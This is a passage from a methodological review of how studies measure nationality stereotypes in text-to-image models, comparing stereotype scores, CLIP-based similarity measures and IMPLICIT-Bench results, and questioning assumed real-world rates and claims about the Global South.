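Dehdashtian and colleagues address this by subtracting the real-world rate. They describe the stereotypical tendency as a comparison between a group and the general population, which is not quite right, since its denominator is random attributes in pictures of the same group. But they are right that it measures something other than exaggeration. Their stereotype score for an attribute $A$ of a group $C$, in a set of images $D$, is

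$$\Psi(A \mid D, C) = \max\left(0,\; P(A \mid D, C) - P^*(A \mid C)\right)$$

where $P(A \mid D, C)$ is the share of the images that show the attribute and $P^*(A \mid C)$ is the share of real people in the group who have it. If the images show it less often than reality does, the score is zero.

They generated 2,000 images per nationality with each of three open models, Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1. Two versions of ChatGPT supplied at least 15 attributes per nationality, each with one sentence describing its presence and one describing its absence. For each image, they used CLIP to find which sentence fitted better. With 2,000 images, the standard error of the share showing an attribute is about one percentage point at most.

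Turbans on Iranians are the clearest case. The real rate used for comparison is 0.2%, so an accurate set of 2,000 images would contain about four turbans. Stable Diffusion 3 put one in 69% of its images, or about 1,380, which gives it a score of 69 − 0.2 = 68.8 points. FLUX.1 did so in 38.2%, for a score of 38.0, and the older Stable Diffusion 2 in 27.3%.

| Group and attribute | Real-world rate used | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.1 |
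|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian, turban | 0.2% | 27.3% (score 27.1) | 69.0% (68.8) | 38.2% (38.0) |
| Iranian, traditional clothes | 50% | 96.2% (46.2) | 94.1% (44.1) | 56.1% (6.1) |
| Indian, tilak or bindi | 50% | 61.7% (11.7) | 59.3% (9.3) | 86.7% (36.7) |
| Mexican, sombrero | 50% | 56.6% (6.6) | 17.6% (0) | 58.6% (8.6) |
| Mexican, moustache | 25% | 77.8% (52.8) | 34.1% (9.1) | 84.7% (59.7) |

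A tilak or bindi is a mark worn on the forehead. The newer models generally scored lower than Stable Diffusion 2, but with many exceptions, including the scores for turbans and FLUX.1's score for moustaches on Mexicans.

Naming a nationality can also change attributes that have little to do with it, such as gender. Stable Diffusion 3 drew men in 78% of its images of "a doctor", but in 98% for an Indian doctor and 100% for an Iranian one. FLUX.1 drew men in only 31.6% of its images of an Indian person, but in all of its images of an Indian doctor. So simply adding a model's defaults for a nationality and a job doesn't predict what it will draw when a prompt names both.

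### Where the real-world rates come from

Subtracting a real-world rate requires knowing the rate. Dehdashtian and colleagues suggest taking it from censuses and online statistics, which works for the share of men among doctors, but there are no such statistics for how many Mexicans wear embroidered clothing. They treat attributes like this as a choice and set the rate at 50%. By the same rule, they assume that half of men have moustaches.

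Of the 15 attributes with published scores, six have a rate of 50% from this rule and two more have the moustache rate of 25%. The 50% rate can't be right for sombreros, since far fewer than half of Mexicans wear one day to day. At an assumed rate of 1%, Stable Diffusion 3's score for sombreros would rise from 0 to 16.6 and FLUX.1's from 8.6 to 57.6. Similarly, for Iranian traditional clothes, FLUX.1 looks almost free of the stereotype at a rate of 50%, but its score would be 51.1 at a rate of 5%.

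The turban result doesn't have this weakness. If the real rate were ten times higher, at 2%, Stable Diffusion 3 would still score 67. In general, the score is convincing when an attribute is rare in real life and common in the pictures, because then even a large error in the real rate changes the score little.

The prompt "a photo of a Mexican person" also doesn't specify which real-world rate the pictures should match. The share of Mexicans who own a sombrero, the share wearing one today and the share who would wear one for a portrait could all be very different.

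CLIP adds some error of its own. On CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, its accuracy was 96% for hats, 95% for moustaches and only 83% for beards. Those figures are for real photographs and don't cover turbans or traditional dress. CLIP also has to pick one of the paired sentences even when neither fits the image. In an example for Tunisians, the choice is between wearing a chechia, a traditional hat, and "not wearing any headwear", and neither describes a man in a baseball cap.

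### Low scores and low variety

The stereotype score doesn't detect low variety, so Dehdashtian and colleagues add the Weighted Alignment Score (WALS), which measures how much a set of images varies in a given attribute.

WALS starts from the CLIP embeddings of all the images of a group. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, finds the main directions $u_i$ along which these embeddings spread out, and gives each a weight $\sigma_i$ that is larger when the spread is larger. The direction of the attribute, $\delta_A$, is the embedding of the sentence describing its presence minus that of the sentence describing its absence. WALS is then the weighted average of how well the attribute's direction lines up with the directions of spread:

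$$\text{WALS}(A) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i \, (\delta_A \cdot u_i)}{\sum_i \sigma_i}$$

Suppose there are two directions, with weights 6 and 2. If the attribute's direction has an alignment of 0.5 with the first and 0.1 with the second, WALS is (6 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.1)/8 = 0.4. With the alignments swapped, WALS is 0.2, since the images now differ mainly in other ways. The sign of each $u_i$ is arbitrary, so alignments can cancel out unless the calculation uses their absolute values.

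Stable Diffusion 3 tended to have lower WALS, a measure of how much images vary along a stereotyped attribute, for all three nationalities. This was true even where it had reduced a stereotype, as with sombreros, which fell to 17.6% of its pictures of Mexicans. In random samples, Dehdashtian and colleagues also found that its faces of Indians were very similar and that its backgrounds and poses varied little. FLUX.1 varied more in hats and turbans than in beards and moustaches, while Stable Diffusion 2 did the reverse. The stereotype score does not measure these differences in variation.

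In their view, an ideal model has a low stereotype score and a high WALS, but these goals conflict for rare attributes. If a model put turbans on 0.2% of Iranians, its pictures would vary little in this respect, and WALS for turbans would probably be low. If it put turbans on half of them, its pictures would vary far more but be badly stereotyped. High variety seems a better goal for attributes that do vary a lot within a population, such as age.

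### Opposite rankings

Both studies cover Indians, Mexicans and Iranians. Each score below from Dehdashtian and colleagues is an average across the nationality's five published attributes and all three models.

| Nationality | Stereotypical tendency (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | Average stereotype score (three later models) |
|---|---|---|
| Indian | 12.08 | 8 points |
| Mexican | 2.17 | 25 points |
| Iranian | 1.16 | 44 points |

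Pictures of Iranians are barely stereotyped by the first measure but are by far the most stereotyped of the three by the second. Some of the difference may be real, since the models are different, but the attribute lists differ too. The five attributes for Iranians include "man" and "old", which are hardly beliefs about Iranians in particular, and these two account for a good part of the high score.

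If the six assumed rates of 50% for clothing and ornaments were all zero, the averages would be about 54 for Iranians, 52 for Mexicans and 28 for Indians. The gap between Iranians and Mexicans therefore depends mostly on guesses, while the lower score for Indians depends on them less.

Jha and colleagues' method is more useful for a broad claim because it covers over a hundred groups and its annotators looked for beliefs that other people had recognised as common. Its results are decent evidence that Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced known stereotypes more often than chance, but not that it stereotyped Nigerians more than Mexicans. The stereotype score is better for a narrow claim about one attribute with a known rate, such as that Stable Diffusion 3 shows far too many Iranians in turbans. Neither method can show that a model is free of stereotypes, because each can only detect those on its list.

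Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, used a simpler measure that requires neither a list of stereotypes nor a real-world rate: whether anyone in a picture wore clothes that looked traditional. He used two commercial models, DALL-E 3 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, to generate pictures of people from 206 countries cooking, drinking coffee, jogging, playing football and working on a laptop. Each model produced one picture per country and activity, and he labelled the clothing by hand. Traditional-looking clothes appeared in 28.4% of the 2,060 pictures. The rate for the newer Gemini model was only slightly lower than for DALL-E 3, at 25.7% against 31.1%.

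One picture per prompt is little evidence about any one country, and which clothes look traditional is subjective. But for jogging and football, Alsudais also labelled whether the clothes were impractical, which doesn't require knowing how many people in a country own traditional dress. The newer model put someone in clothes unsuited to the sport in 18.2% of those pictures, compared with 13.6% for DALL-E 3.

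## Measuring the pull toward the stereotype

Jha and colleagues define "stereotypical pull" as a model's tendency to draw the stereotype of a group both when the prompt is neutral and when it specifies something else. "Poor" is on their list of stereotypes for Bangladeshis, so a model with a strong pull would draw someone who looks poor for both "a Bangladeshi person" and "a rich Bangladeshi person". The nationality can likewise override an implied part of the prompt, as when a model dresses a jogger from some country in clothes unsuited to running.

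A model can default to a stereotype and still follow prompts that contradict it. For example, it might draw Bangladeshis as poor by default but draw convincingly rich ones when the prompt includes the word "rich". A user who notices the default can then fix it by adding a word. If the model ignores that word, rewording the prompt may not help.

### Early failures with explicit requests

In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues tried prompts that contradicted a stereotype on Stable Diffusion and DALL-E. The prompt "a poor person" had produced faces with dark skin, so they asked Stable Diffusion for "a white poor person". Most of the new faces still had darker skin, though the model added features such as blue eyes.

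Prompts for an African man with "his fancy house" and with "his mansion" both produced pictures of a simple hut or a broken-down building. "A wealthy African man and his house" produced a man in a Western suit, but with the same kind of house. Photographs of the requested scene exist on the web, since Google Image Search returned an African man in opulent African clothes in front of an ornate house.

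Adding "from diverse cultures" to a prompt gave more varied software developers and flight attendants. But in 100 pictures for "exotic" and 100 for "terrorist", the people still had darker skin in the first set and still looked Middle Eastern in the second. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the model takes "diverse" to mean different from white Americans.

One of their DALL-E examples has a useful control. For "a disabled woman leading a meeting", the model drew a visibly disabled woman who seemed to be listening to someone else lead. When "blonde" replaced "disabled" in the prompt, the woman led the meeting. So DALL-E could draw a woman leading a meeting, and the word "disabled" seems to have changed her role.

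These examples show that a counter-stereotypical request can fail, but not how often. Bianchi and colleagues deliberately chose striking cases and didn't report success rates. A few prompts can't establish their conclusion that Stable Diffusion is "fundamentally unable to disentangle poverty from Blackness", because a model that drew the mansion one time in five would usually have produced the same hut.

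### Comparing three sets of pictures

Jha and colleagues looked for the pull across all 135 of their nationalities. They used Stable Diffusion to generate 15 pictures per prompt, which gave three sets of pictures for each group:

- **Default (d):** the prompt names only the group, as in "an Ethiopian person".
- **Stereotypical (s):** the prompt adds one of the group's listed visual stereotypes, as in "an Ethiopian person described as skinny".
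- **Non-stereotypical (ns):** the prompt has the same form but adds a visual attribute that isn't on the group's list, such as "rich".

The second and third sets also include "photo" and "portrait" versions of the prompts.

They then compared the sets by their average CLIP cosine similarity, which for two sets $A$ and $B$ is

$$S(A,B) = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{b \in B} \cos(a,b)$$

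This gives three numbers per group: $S(d,s)$, $S(d,ns)$ and $S(s,ns)$. If $S(d,s)$ is larger than $S(d,ns)$, the default looks more like the stereotype than like the alternative. The difference between them can be called the lean:

$$\text{lean} = S(d,s) - S(d,ns)$$

| Group | S(d,s) | S(d,ns) | S(s,ns) | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladeshi | 0.9503 | 0.9238 | 0.9099 | 0.0265 |
| Swiss | 0.8826 | 0.8344 | 0.8267 | 0.0482 |

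The lean is 0.9503 − 0.9238 = 0.0265 for Bangladeshis and 0.8826 − 0.8344 = 0.0482 for the Swiss. Both defaults are closer to the stereotype, and the Swiss lean is nearly twice as large.

The third similarity, $S(s,ns)$, compares a group's stereotypical pictures with its non-stereotypical ones. It is 0.91 for Bangladeshis and 0.83 for the Swiss, so the two kinds of picture are much more alike for Bangladeshis. For example, the pictures of poor and rich Bangladeshis look very similar, while those of poor and rich Swiss people are easy to tell apart. Jha and colleagues found high values of $S(s,ns)$ especially for the Global South.

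The larger Swiss lean may partly reflect a difference in scale. The Bangladeshi similarities are all close to 1, so they can't differ much from each other. Dividing the lean by $1 - S(s,ns)$, the gap between the stereotypical and non-stereotypical sets, roughly corrects for this. The result is 0.0265/0.0901 ≈ 0.29 for Bangladeshis and 0.0482/0.1733 ≈ 0.28 for the Swiss, so the two defaults lean about equally far relative to that gap.

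The lean is positive for 121 of the 135 groups. If defaults were equally likely to lean either way, it would be positive for about half of them, and chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large. The exceptions include Japanese, Moroccan, Gambian and Welsh people.

Results for single groups are much less reliable, and some conflict with Jha and colleagues' own annotation study. In that study, Lebanese people had one of the highest stereotypical tendencies, with listed stereotypes about 52 times as likely to appear as random attributes, yet their default is closer to the non-stereotypical pictures (0.854 against 0.831). Iranians had a ratio of only 1.16, but their lean of 0.057 is twice that of Bangladeshis. Canadians have one of the largest leans, 0.13, but they and the Swiss are among the groups with only one listed visual stereotype, so a single word determines each group's whole stereotypical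 set.

### Is CLIP a fair ruler?

Jha and colleagues report no human check of these similarities, so the result depends on whether CLIP measures the right thing. CLIP may distinguish pictures of some groups less finely than others, because its training images came from the English-language internet and probably included fewer pictures of Bangladeshis than of Americans. Jha and colleagues used only CLIP, and repeating the comparison with a second kind of embedding would help to check for this problem. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used both CLIP and embeddings made specifically for faces to measure how alike the generated portraits within each racial group were.

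Coarser measurement would change the size of a lean but not its direction. If CLIP halved every difference among pictures of Bangladeshis, their lean would halve too but stay positive. This problem should therefore have little effect on the count of 121 groups, but it could distort comparisons between groups, such as 0.0265 against 0.0482 or 0.91 against 0.83.

Another problem is that the average similarity between two sets depends partly on how varied each set is, which could change the direction of the measured pull. Suppose every default picture has the embedding (1, 0), and both stereotypical pictures have (0.8, 0.6). One non-stereotypical picture is at (1, 0), identical to the defaults, and the other is at (0.28, −0.96).

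| Set | Similarities to the default | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical | 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Non-stereotypical | 1.00 and 0.28 | 0.64 |

The lean is 0.16 toward the stereotype, although the picture most like the default is a non-stereotypical one. The average directions of the two sets are equally far from the default, and the non-stereotypical set scores lower only because its pictures are more spread out. This could easily happen with real lists. "Thin", "skinny" and "underweight" would all produce similar pictures of Sudanese people, while attributes picked from the rest of the list would produce a mixture. The average similarity within each set would show how much this matters, but the published tables give only the similarities between sets.

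The stereotypical and non-stereotypical prompts use the same sentence forms, so the words "photo" and "portrait" shouldn't favour either set, but the attributes aren't matched. A non-stereotypical attribute is any attribute that isn't on the group's list of stereotypes, and it needn't be the opposite of one. The full list of visual attributes includes "elephant" and "champagne", and adding an elephant changes a portrait far more than adding "fashionable" does. These differences should partly even out across 135 groups, because one group's stereotypes can serve as another's non-stereotypical attributes, but they could easily decide the result for a single group.

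Direct tests of CLIP have given mixed results. In *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024) showed people in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia a reference picture and two others, and asked which of the two showed an object more like the one in the reference. CLIP matched their answers better than Inceptionv3, an older network that researchers often use to evaluate image generators. Jha and colleagues also compare one picture with another, but Hall and colleagues used pictures of objects such as bags, cars and cooking pots rather than people.

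*VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora and Reveals Challenges in Bias Mitigation* (2026) compared a CLIP-based measure with human counts of the men and European Americans in videos about occupations and awards. The two agreed on the direction of the bias. This is also mild evidence that such a measure can be trusted for the direction of a bias, but it is little evidence about whether the measure gets the size right.

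CLIP does worse at comparing a picture with a description. Hall and colleagues found it generally unreliable for judging whether a picture represented a region. Basu and colleagues found that, for prompts without a country name, CLIP scored Stable Diffusion's pictures as more representative than DALL-E 2's, while human ratings showed no significant difference. In *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), people's quality ratings fell by an average of 44% as models repeatedly edited pictures of different countries, but the CLIP score rose slightly. These results don't apply directly to Jha and colleagues' method, which never compares a picture with text.

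CLIP also responds to details unrelated to stereotypes. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* found that facial expression affected CLIP's associations with a face more than age did, and that lighting affected them as much as age did. If Stable Diffusion drew both "a Bangladeshi person" and "a poor Bangladeshi person" without a smile, that alone could increase the similarity CLIP measures between the two sets.

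The measure has a more basic limit for the second part of the pull. A high $S(s,ns)$ could mean that Stable Diffusion generated a poor person despite the word "rich" in the prompt, or that it generated a rich person with the same face, pose and background as before. To distinguish these cases, a person or an automated system has to judge whether each picture matches the prompt.

### Asking for both sides of a stereotype

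Yue Dai and colleagues built *IMPLICIT-Bench* to measure this pull. The benchmark consists of prompt triplets that each describe one scene in three ways, such as "a person sprinting on a track field", "a Black person sprinting on a track field" and "a White person sprinting on a track field". The neutral prompt shows the model's default. The other two test whether the model follows a request that matches the stereotype (here, that Black people are athletic) and one that goes against it.

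The stereotypes come from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two collections of sentence pairs that people wrote to test language models. Dai and colleagues had a language model turn the pairs into 4,705 candidate scenes. They then used Qwen-Image, an open image generator from Alibaba, to make three pictures for each of the three prompts, one from each of three random starting points.

Next, two vision-language models scored every picture from 0 to 5 for how strongly it showed the stereotype. If the neutral, stereotypical and opposite pictures score $s_n$, $s_s$ and $s_a$, the lean of the neutral picture is

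$$\Delta x = |s_n - s_a| - |s_n - s_s|$$

For example, if the neutral picture scores 4, the stereotypical one 5 and the opposite one 1, the lean is |4 − 1| − |4 − 5| = 2. A positive value means the neutral picture is closer to the stereotypical one.

Dai and colleagues kept a scene if its average lean over the three starting points was positive according to either judge, which left 1,831 of the 4,705 scenes. They did this to study scenes in which a stereotyped default exists, so the benchmark's headline rates don't describe ordinary prompts.

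Several figures give an idea of the wider picture:

- Before selection, only about a third of the scenes leaned toward the stereotype according to one of the judges.
- The average lean in CLIP embeddings was −0.003 before selection, which is practically zero, and +0.046 afterwards.
- Stable Diffusion 3, which played no part in the selection, leaned toward the stereotype in 50.4% of the kept scenes and 17.5% of the rejected ones. That works out at about 30% of all the candidates.

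Some of the selected scenes also qualified by chance. When Dai and colleagues generated new pictures for 300 of them, 61% leaned toward the stereotype again, compared with 9% of 300 rejected scenes. The defaults are therefore real on the whole, but selection made them look stronger than they are.

The near-zero CLIP average seems to conflict with Jha and colleagues' finding that depictions of 121 of 135 groups lean toward the stereotype. The two studies used different models and stereotypes, and many of the candidate scenes involve jobs or gender, not nationality. Dai and colleagues compare a stereotype with its opposite, while Jha and colleagues compare it with attributes that may have little to do with the group. The second comparison is more likely to show a pull toward the stereotype, which probably accounts for some of the gap.

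CLIP's ratings of which pictures lean toward the stereotype also correlate only weakly with those of the two vision-language judges. The correlations on the selected scenes are 0.22 and 0.25, compared with 0.45 between the two judges.

### Checking the judges against people

Twelve student volunteers from the research group rated the pictures for 100 random scenes from the benchmark, without knowing which prompt had produced which picture. On the same scale from 0 to 5, they gave the stereotypical pictures an average of 3.78, the neutral ones 3.17 and the opposite ones 1.60. The neutral pictures thus scored much closer to the stereotypical ones than to the opposite ones, as the selection was meant to ensure. The volunteers' average ratings correlated with the two judges' scores at 0.76 and 0.78. When asked whether the associations were real stereotypes, the volunteers answered "yes" 76% of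 the time and "no" 7%.

Individual scores could still be badly wrong. The volunteers saw almost no male stereotype in a picture of a woman in a home office with hunting trophies on the wall, giving it an average of 0.42. Both judges gave it a 4, apparently because of the trophies.

For the main results, Dai and colleagues therefore used a simpler question. They gave a vision-language model the picture and two descriptions in random order, such as "Black person" and "White person", and asked it to choose the better fit or answer "neither". They didn't indicate which description was the stereotype.

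### Defaults in the selected scenes

With this question, the judge found the stereotype in 52.5% of Qwen-Image's neutral pictures, the opposite in 5.4%, and no clear sign of either in the remaining 42%. A second judge, GPT-5.4, answered "neither" more often, for 60% of the pictures, but it also found the stereotype about ten times as often as the opposite (37.0% against 3.5%). The two judges contradicted each other on fewer than 1% of the pictures.

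The neutral prompts don't state the attribute, but the scene may hint at it. In a check of 300 candidate scenes, a language model found only 37% of the neutral prompts free of hints toward either side. Pictures made from prompts with a hint leaned further in the direction of that hint than pictures made from a bare "a photo of" prompt about the same subject. Some of the stereotyped defaults may therefore be reasonable readings of the scene.

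Dai and colleagues also ran the neutral prompts through three other generators. The main judge scored all the pictures from 0 to 5, and a third vision-language model, InternVL3, rescored those for 297 of the scenes.

| Generator | Main judge | InternVL3 | Pictures returned | Pictures matching the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 3.49 | 1.68 | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Qwen-Image | 3.39 | 1.65 | 100% | 87.5% |
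| Stable Diffusion 3 | 3.22 | 1.36 | 100% | 77.9% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 3.16 | 1.53 | 78.8% | 98.2% |

GPT Image 2 scored highest with both judges, even though the selection favoured scenes in which Qwen-Image produced stereotyped images. The differences between the models are small, and how high the scores are depends heavily on the judge. InternVL3's scores are about half as high as the main judge's and agree less well with the human ratings (a correlation of 0.46), so the main judge's scores are probably closer to what people would see.

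Nano Banana 2's score is hard to compare with the others because its average covers only the prompts it accepted. It returned no picture for 44% of the race prompts and 30% of the religion prompts. For example, it refused "Bangladesh's social environment toward women" on all three attempts.

The same commercial models appear less biased when prompts are not chosen for producing a stereotyped default. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2026) used 140 prompts in English and Korean that each describe two people without saying which of them has some trait or problem. In one prompt, either a truck driver or an optometrist fails to help with an event. The researchers labelled each picture themselves as biased, counter-biased or neutral, and judged 25.9% of the photographs from four commercial models to be biased.

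For English prompts, 17.7% of GPT Image 2's photographs were biased, 14.5% went against the stereotype, and 67.7% were neutral. With fewer than 70 pictures, the three-percentage-point difference between biased and counter-biased pictures could easily be chance. When the prompt asked for a four-panel comic instead, biased pictures rose to 40.3% and counter-biased ones to 43.3%. Neutral results become rare because a comic has to show who did what, so the rise in biased pictures isn't evidence that GPT Image 2 leaned toward the stereotype. Nano Banana 2's comics did lean somewhat toward it, with 44.9% biased and 36.2% counter-biased.

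### When the prompt asks for the opposite

Across all 1,831 scenes in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Qwen-Image produced the stereotype 72.0% of the time when asked for it and the opposite 48.1% of the time when asked for that. Dai and colleagues then grouped the scenes by how many of each scene's three neutral pictures showed the stereotype.

| Neutral pictures showing the stereotype | Scenes | Stereotype requests that succeeded | Opposite requests that succeeded | Opposite requests that produced the stereotype |
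|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 667 | 37.7% | 38.9% | 2.8% |
| One or two | 398 | 80.9% | 53.3% | 12.4% |
| All three | 765 | 97.3% | 53.5% | 31.0% |

Where the default was strongest, 97% of requests for the stereotype succeeded, compared with 54% of requests for its opposite. The 97% is unsurprising, since the model already drew the stereotype in these scenes without being asked. The success rate of requests for the opposite is more informative, and it doesn't fall as the default gets stronger. It is lowest in scenes with no default, probably because many of those involve attributes that are hard to draw or recognise, which makes both kinds of request fail.

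Opposite requests fail differently depending on the strength of the default. In scenes with no default, only about one failure in 20 shows the stereotype, and the rest show neither attribute clearly. Where the default is strongest, two failures in three show the stereotype. For "a woman mover helping with relocation", Qwen-Image drew a man in every picture that Dai and colleagues sampled. These figures give a rate for the behaviour that Bianchi and colleagues had illustrated with huts and mansions.

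The pattern held with a different judge and with new pictures. When GPT-5.4 labelled the pictures and grouped the scenes, the success rates in the scenes with the strongest default were 97.0% for stereotype requests and 59.4% for opposite ones. In 300 scenes with newly generated pictures, they were 97.6% and 51.9%. Stable Diffusion 3 did worse. In the scenes where its own default was strongest, it followed 96.4% of stereotype requests but only 37.8% of opposite ones, and it produced the stereotype for 47.6% of the opposite requests.

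Dai and colleagues point out that this is a correlation. A strong default might cause the failures, but both might have the same cause, such as a lack of training pictures of female movers. They also measured these success rates only for Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3. GPT Image 2 matched almost every neutral prompt, so it may well be better at following opposite requests too, but the benchmark has no results on that.

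### Why nationality remains difficult

*IMPLICIT-Bench* has a separate category for nationality, but its results are too weak to support firm conclusions. The category has only 35 scenes. In one, a person stands near a bowl of spaghetti in a cozy kitchen, and the judge has to decide whether the person is Italian or American. Unless the model adds a flag or a costume, the picture may not contain enough information to tell.

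Dai and colleagues tested this by checking how often both explicit requests succeeded from the same random start. According to the main judge, both succeeded 53% of the time for gender but only 7% for nationality. The judge labeled 86% of the neutral pictures in the nationality scenes "neither". A low rate of stereotyped defaults in these scenes could therefore mean that the model avoids the stereotype, or just that it isn't visible in the pictures. The direction of the lean also depends on the scorer, since it is positive according to CLIP and one judge but negative according to the other judge.

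The spaghetti prompt tests which nationality the model adds to a scene, whereas Jha and colleagues' prompts, such as "a Bangladeshi person", test which attributes it adds to a named nationality. *IMPLICIT-Bench* includes some prompts that name a nationality, but it files them under race. One triplet consists of a prompt for "Eritrean people in a simple economic portrait" and its "impoverished" and "wealthy" versions. Wealth is easier to recognise in a picture than Italian citizenship, so a larger set of such triplets could test the pull on named nationalities directly. Dai and colleagues don't report separate results for these prompts, so the broadest evidence on nationality is still Jha and colleagues' CLIP comparison, which covers only one model, Stable Diffusion 1.4.

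## How the pull differs between the Global North and the Global South

Jha and colleagues conclude that the stereotypical pull is stronger for groups from the Global South. Two quantities from their similarity tables are relevant to this conclusion. The first is the lean toward the stereotype, $S(d,s) - S(d,ns)$. The second is the similarity between the stereotypical and non-stereotypical pictures, $S(s,ns)$, which can be called sameness because a high value means the pictures hardly change when the prompt does.

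| Group | Lean | Sameness | Lean ÷ (1 − sameness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Sudanese | 0.018 | 0.961 | 0.47 |
| Ethiopian | 0.012 | 0.945 | 0.23 |
| United States | 0.039 | 0.800 | 0.20 |
| Canadian | 0.132 | 0.836 | 0.80 |

The pull is weaker for the two African groups than for the two North American ones when measured only by how far the images lean toward stereotypes. The African groups stand out only in how similar their images are to one another, and the claim about the Global South is based mainly on that similarity.

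### Why sameness limits the lean

If a group's stereotypical and non-stereotypical pictures are nearly identical, its default can't be much closer to one set than to the other. In the simplest case, the pictures within each set are all alike and the default is exactly the stereotype. Then $S(d,s) = 1$ and $S(d,ns) = S(s,ns)$, so

$$\text{lean} = 1 - S(s,ns)$$

A default that matched a group's stereotype perfectly would produce a lean of 0.039 for South Sudanese people and 0.200 for Americans. The Canadian lean of 0.132 is more than three times the South Sudanese figure.

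A default can lean somewhat further than this if it is more extreme than the stereotypical pictures, for example if the people in pictures of "a South Sudanese person" look even thinner than those in pictures of "a skinny South Sudanese person". The lean still can't exceed $\sqrt{2(1 - S(s,ns))}$, which also shrinks as sameness rises.

The last column of the table divides each lean by $1 - S(s,ns)$, as in the earlier comparison of Bangladeshis with the Swiss. *ViSAGe* reports neither this column nor the medians below, but both can be calculated from its published similarities. For the medians, the North consists of Europe (including Russia), the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and Israel, which gives 38 Northern groups and 97 Southern ones.

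| Median | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Lean | about 0.03 | about 0.025 |
| Sameness | about 0.83 | about 0.92 |
| Lean ÷ (1 − sameness) | about 0.17 | about 0.3 |

The typical pull toward stereotypes is about the same in the Global North and the Global South, and if anything slightly larger in the North. As a share of the largest pull possible, however, it is nearly twice as large in the South.

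Whether the ratio supports the claim depends on why the pictures are so similar. If CLIP distinguishes Southern pictures less finely, the ratio is a reasonable correction, and the pull really is stronger in the South. But a Northern group with varied pictures within each set would get a low ratio even if its default were just as close to the stereotype. The difference in similarity is therefore much better established than any difference in how far the defaults lean toward stereotypes.

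The difference in sameness is large. Ukrainians have the highest value of any European group, 0.876, and about 80 groups outside Europe exceed it. Sameness also varies widely within the South. The median is about 0.94 in sub-Saharan Africa but 0.88 in South America, roughly halfway to the Northern figure. Turks (0.813) and Lebanese people (0.816) have lower sameness than the Swiss (0.827), and Argentines (0.828) have nearly the same value as the Swiss.

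### Changing the activity instead

Another experiment on Stable Diffusion found a similar divide without using a list of stereotypes. In *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators*, Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues (2025) generated 25 pictures for each combination of country and activity, including cooking, hiking, being at work, playing golf and getting groceries (for example, "Person from Libya getting groceries"). They used CLIP to compare these with pictures of "a person" from the same country with no activity specified.

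The average similarity was 0.40 for three Northern countries and 0.74 for 13 Southern ones. The lowest Southern score, 0.63 for Colombia, was higher than the highest Northern one, 0.42 for both the UK and Australia. Papua New Guinea scored 0.88. Its people appeared shirtless with face paint whatever they were doing, whereas Americans and Britons wore aprons to cook and polo shirts to play golf. Some of the Egyptians cooked in the striped headcloth of the pharaohs.

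The three Northern countries are a narrow sample. All are English-speaking, and Ghosh and colleagues chose them because earlier work had found that their people resembled the model's default "person". The experiment therefore can't show whether Poles or Portuguese people would score closer to Americans or to Colombians. The scores also depend on CLIP, which could share a weakness with Stable Diffusion. Ghosh and colleagues argue that CLIP adds no bias of its own here because Stable Diffusion uses it internally, but that doesn't rule out a shared weakness. Still, the costumes are visible without CLIP and are good evidence that some of the sameness is real.

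Adding "Indigenous" to a prompt for an American or an Australian also put the person in traditional dress for nearly every activity, so nationality isn't the only cause of this effect.

### Offensive stereotypes

A model could lean equally far toward the stereotypes of two groups and still treat one of them worse, because "poor" is a more offensive stereotype than "rich". Jha and colleagues therefore gave each group an offensiveness score:

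$$O(g) = L(\text{stereo}, g) \times \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} O(a_i, g)$$

Here $O(a_i, g)$ is *SeeGULL*'s offensiveness rating for the $i$-th stereotype that annotators found in the group's pictures, and $L(\text{stereo}, g)$ is the average likelihood of the group's stereotypes. If annotators found two stereotypes, rated 3 and 1, and the average likelihood was 0.2, the score would be 0.2 × 2 = 0.4.

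Jha and colleagues found that depictions of people from Africa, South America and South East Asia were more offensive. Jordanians, Uruguayans, Gabonese, Laotians and Albanians had the most offensive depictions, and Australians, Swedes, Danes, Norwegians and Nepalese the least. Albania and Nepal don't fit a North-South pattern, and Uruguay is one of the richer countries in South America.

The ranking is also hard to reconcile with the formula. Annotators ticked stereotypes only about 2% of the time for Jordanians and 38% for Sudanese people. For Jordanians to score higher, their stereotypes would need an average rating roughly 19 times that of the Sudanese ones. This could happen if the Sudanese stereotypes, such as "thin", have ratings near zero. It seems more likely that the published scores, which Jha and colleagues describe as normalised, give less weight to likelihood than the formula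 does. In that case, the scores mostly reflect which groups have offensive stereotypes in the list, and are a weaker measure of how often Stable Diffusion depicted those stereotypes.

### Variety compared with real photographs

Sameness describes how little the pictures change from one prompt to another, which is separate from how much they vary when the prompt stays the same. In *DIG In*, an early study of variation within a single prompt, Hall, Ross and colleagues (2023) used household objects instead of people. They ran five image generators, including two versions of Stable Diffusion, on prompts such as "car in Africa" and compared the results with real photographs from each region. They used 27 kinds of object from one photo collection, GeoDE, which consists of pictures that residents took themselves, with 180 photos of each object per region.

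They measured two things, using embeddings from the older network Inceptionv3:

- **Realism** is the share of generated pictures that lie close to some real photo from the region.
- **Diversity** is the share of real photos that have a generated picture close by.

The generators tended to score worse on both realism and diversity for Africa and West Asia than for Europe. The two are scored separately, so a model that repeatedly drew one convincing type of African house would score well on realism but badly on diversity. Adding a place to the prompt also reduced diversity, and a newer version of Stable Diffusion ranked below an older one on every measure.

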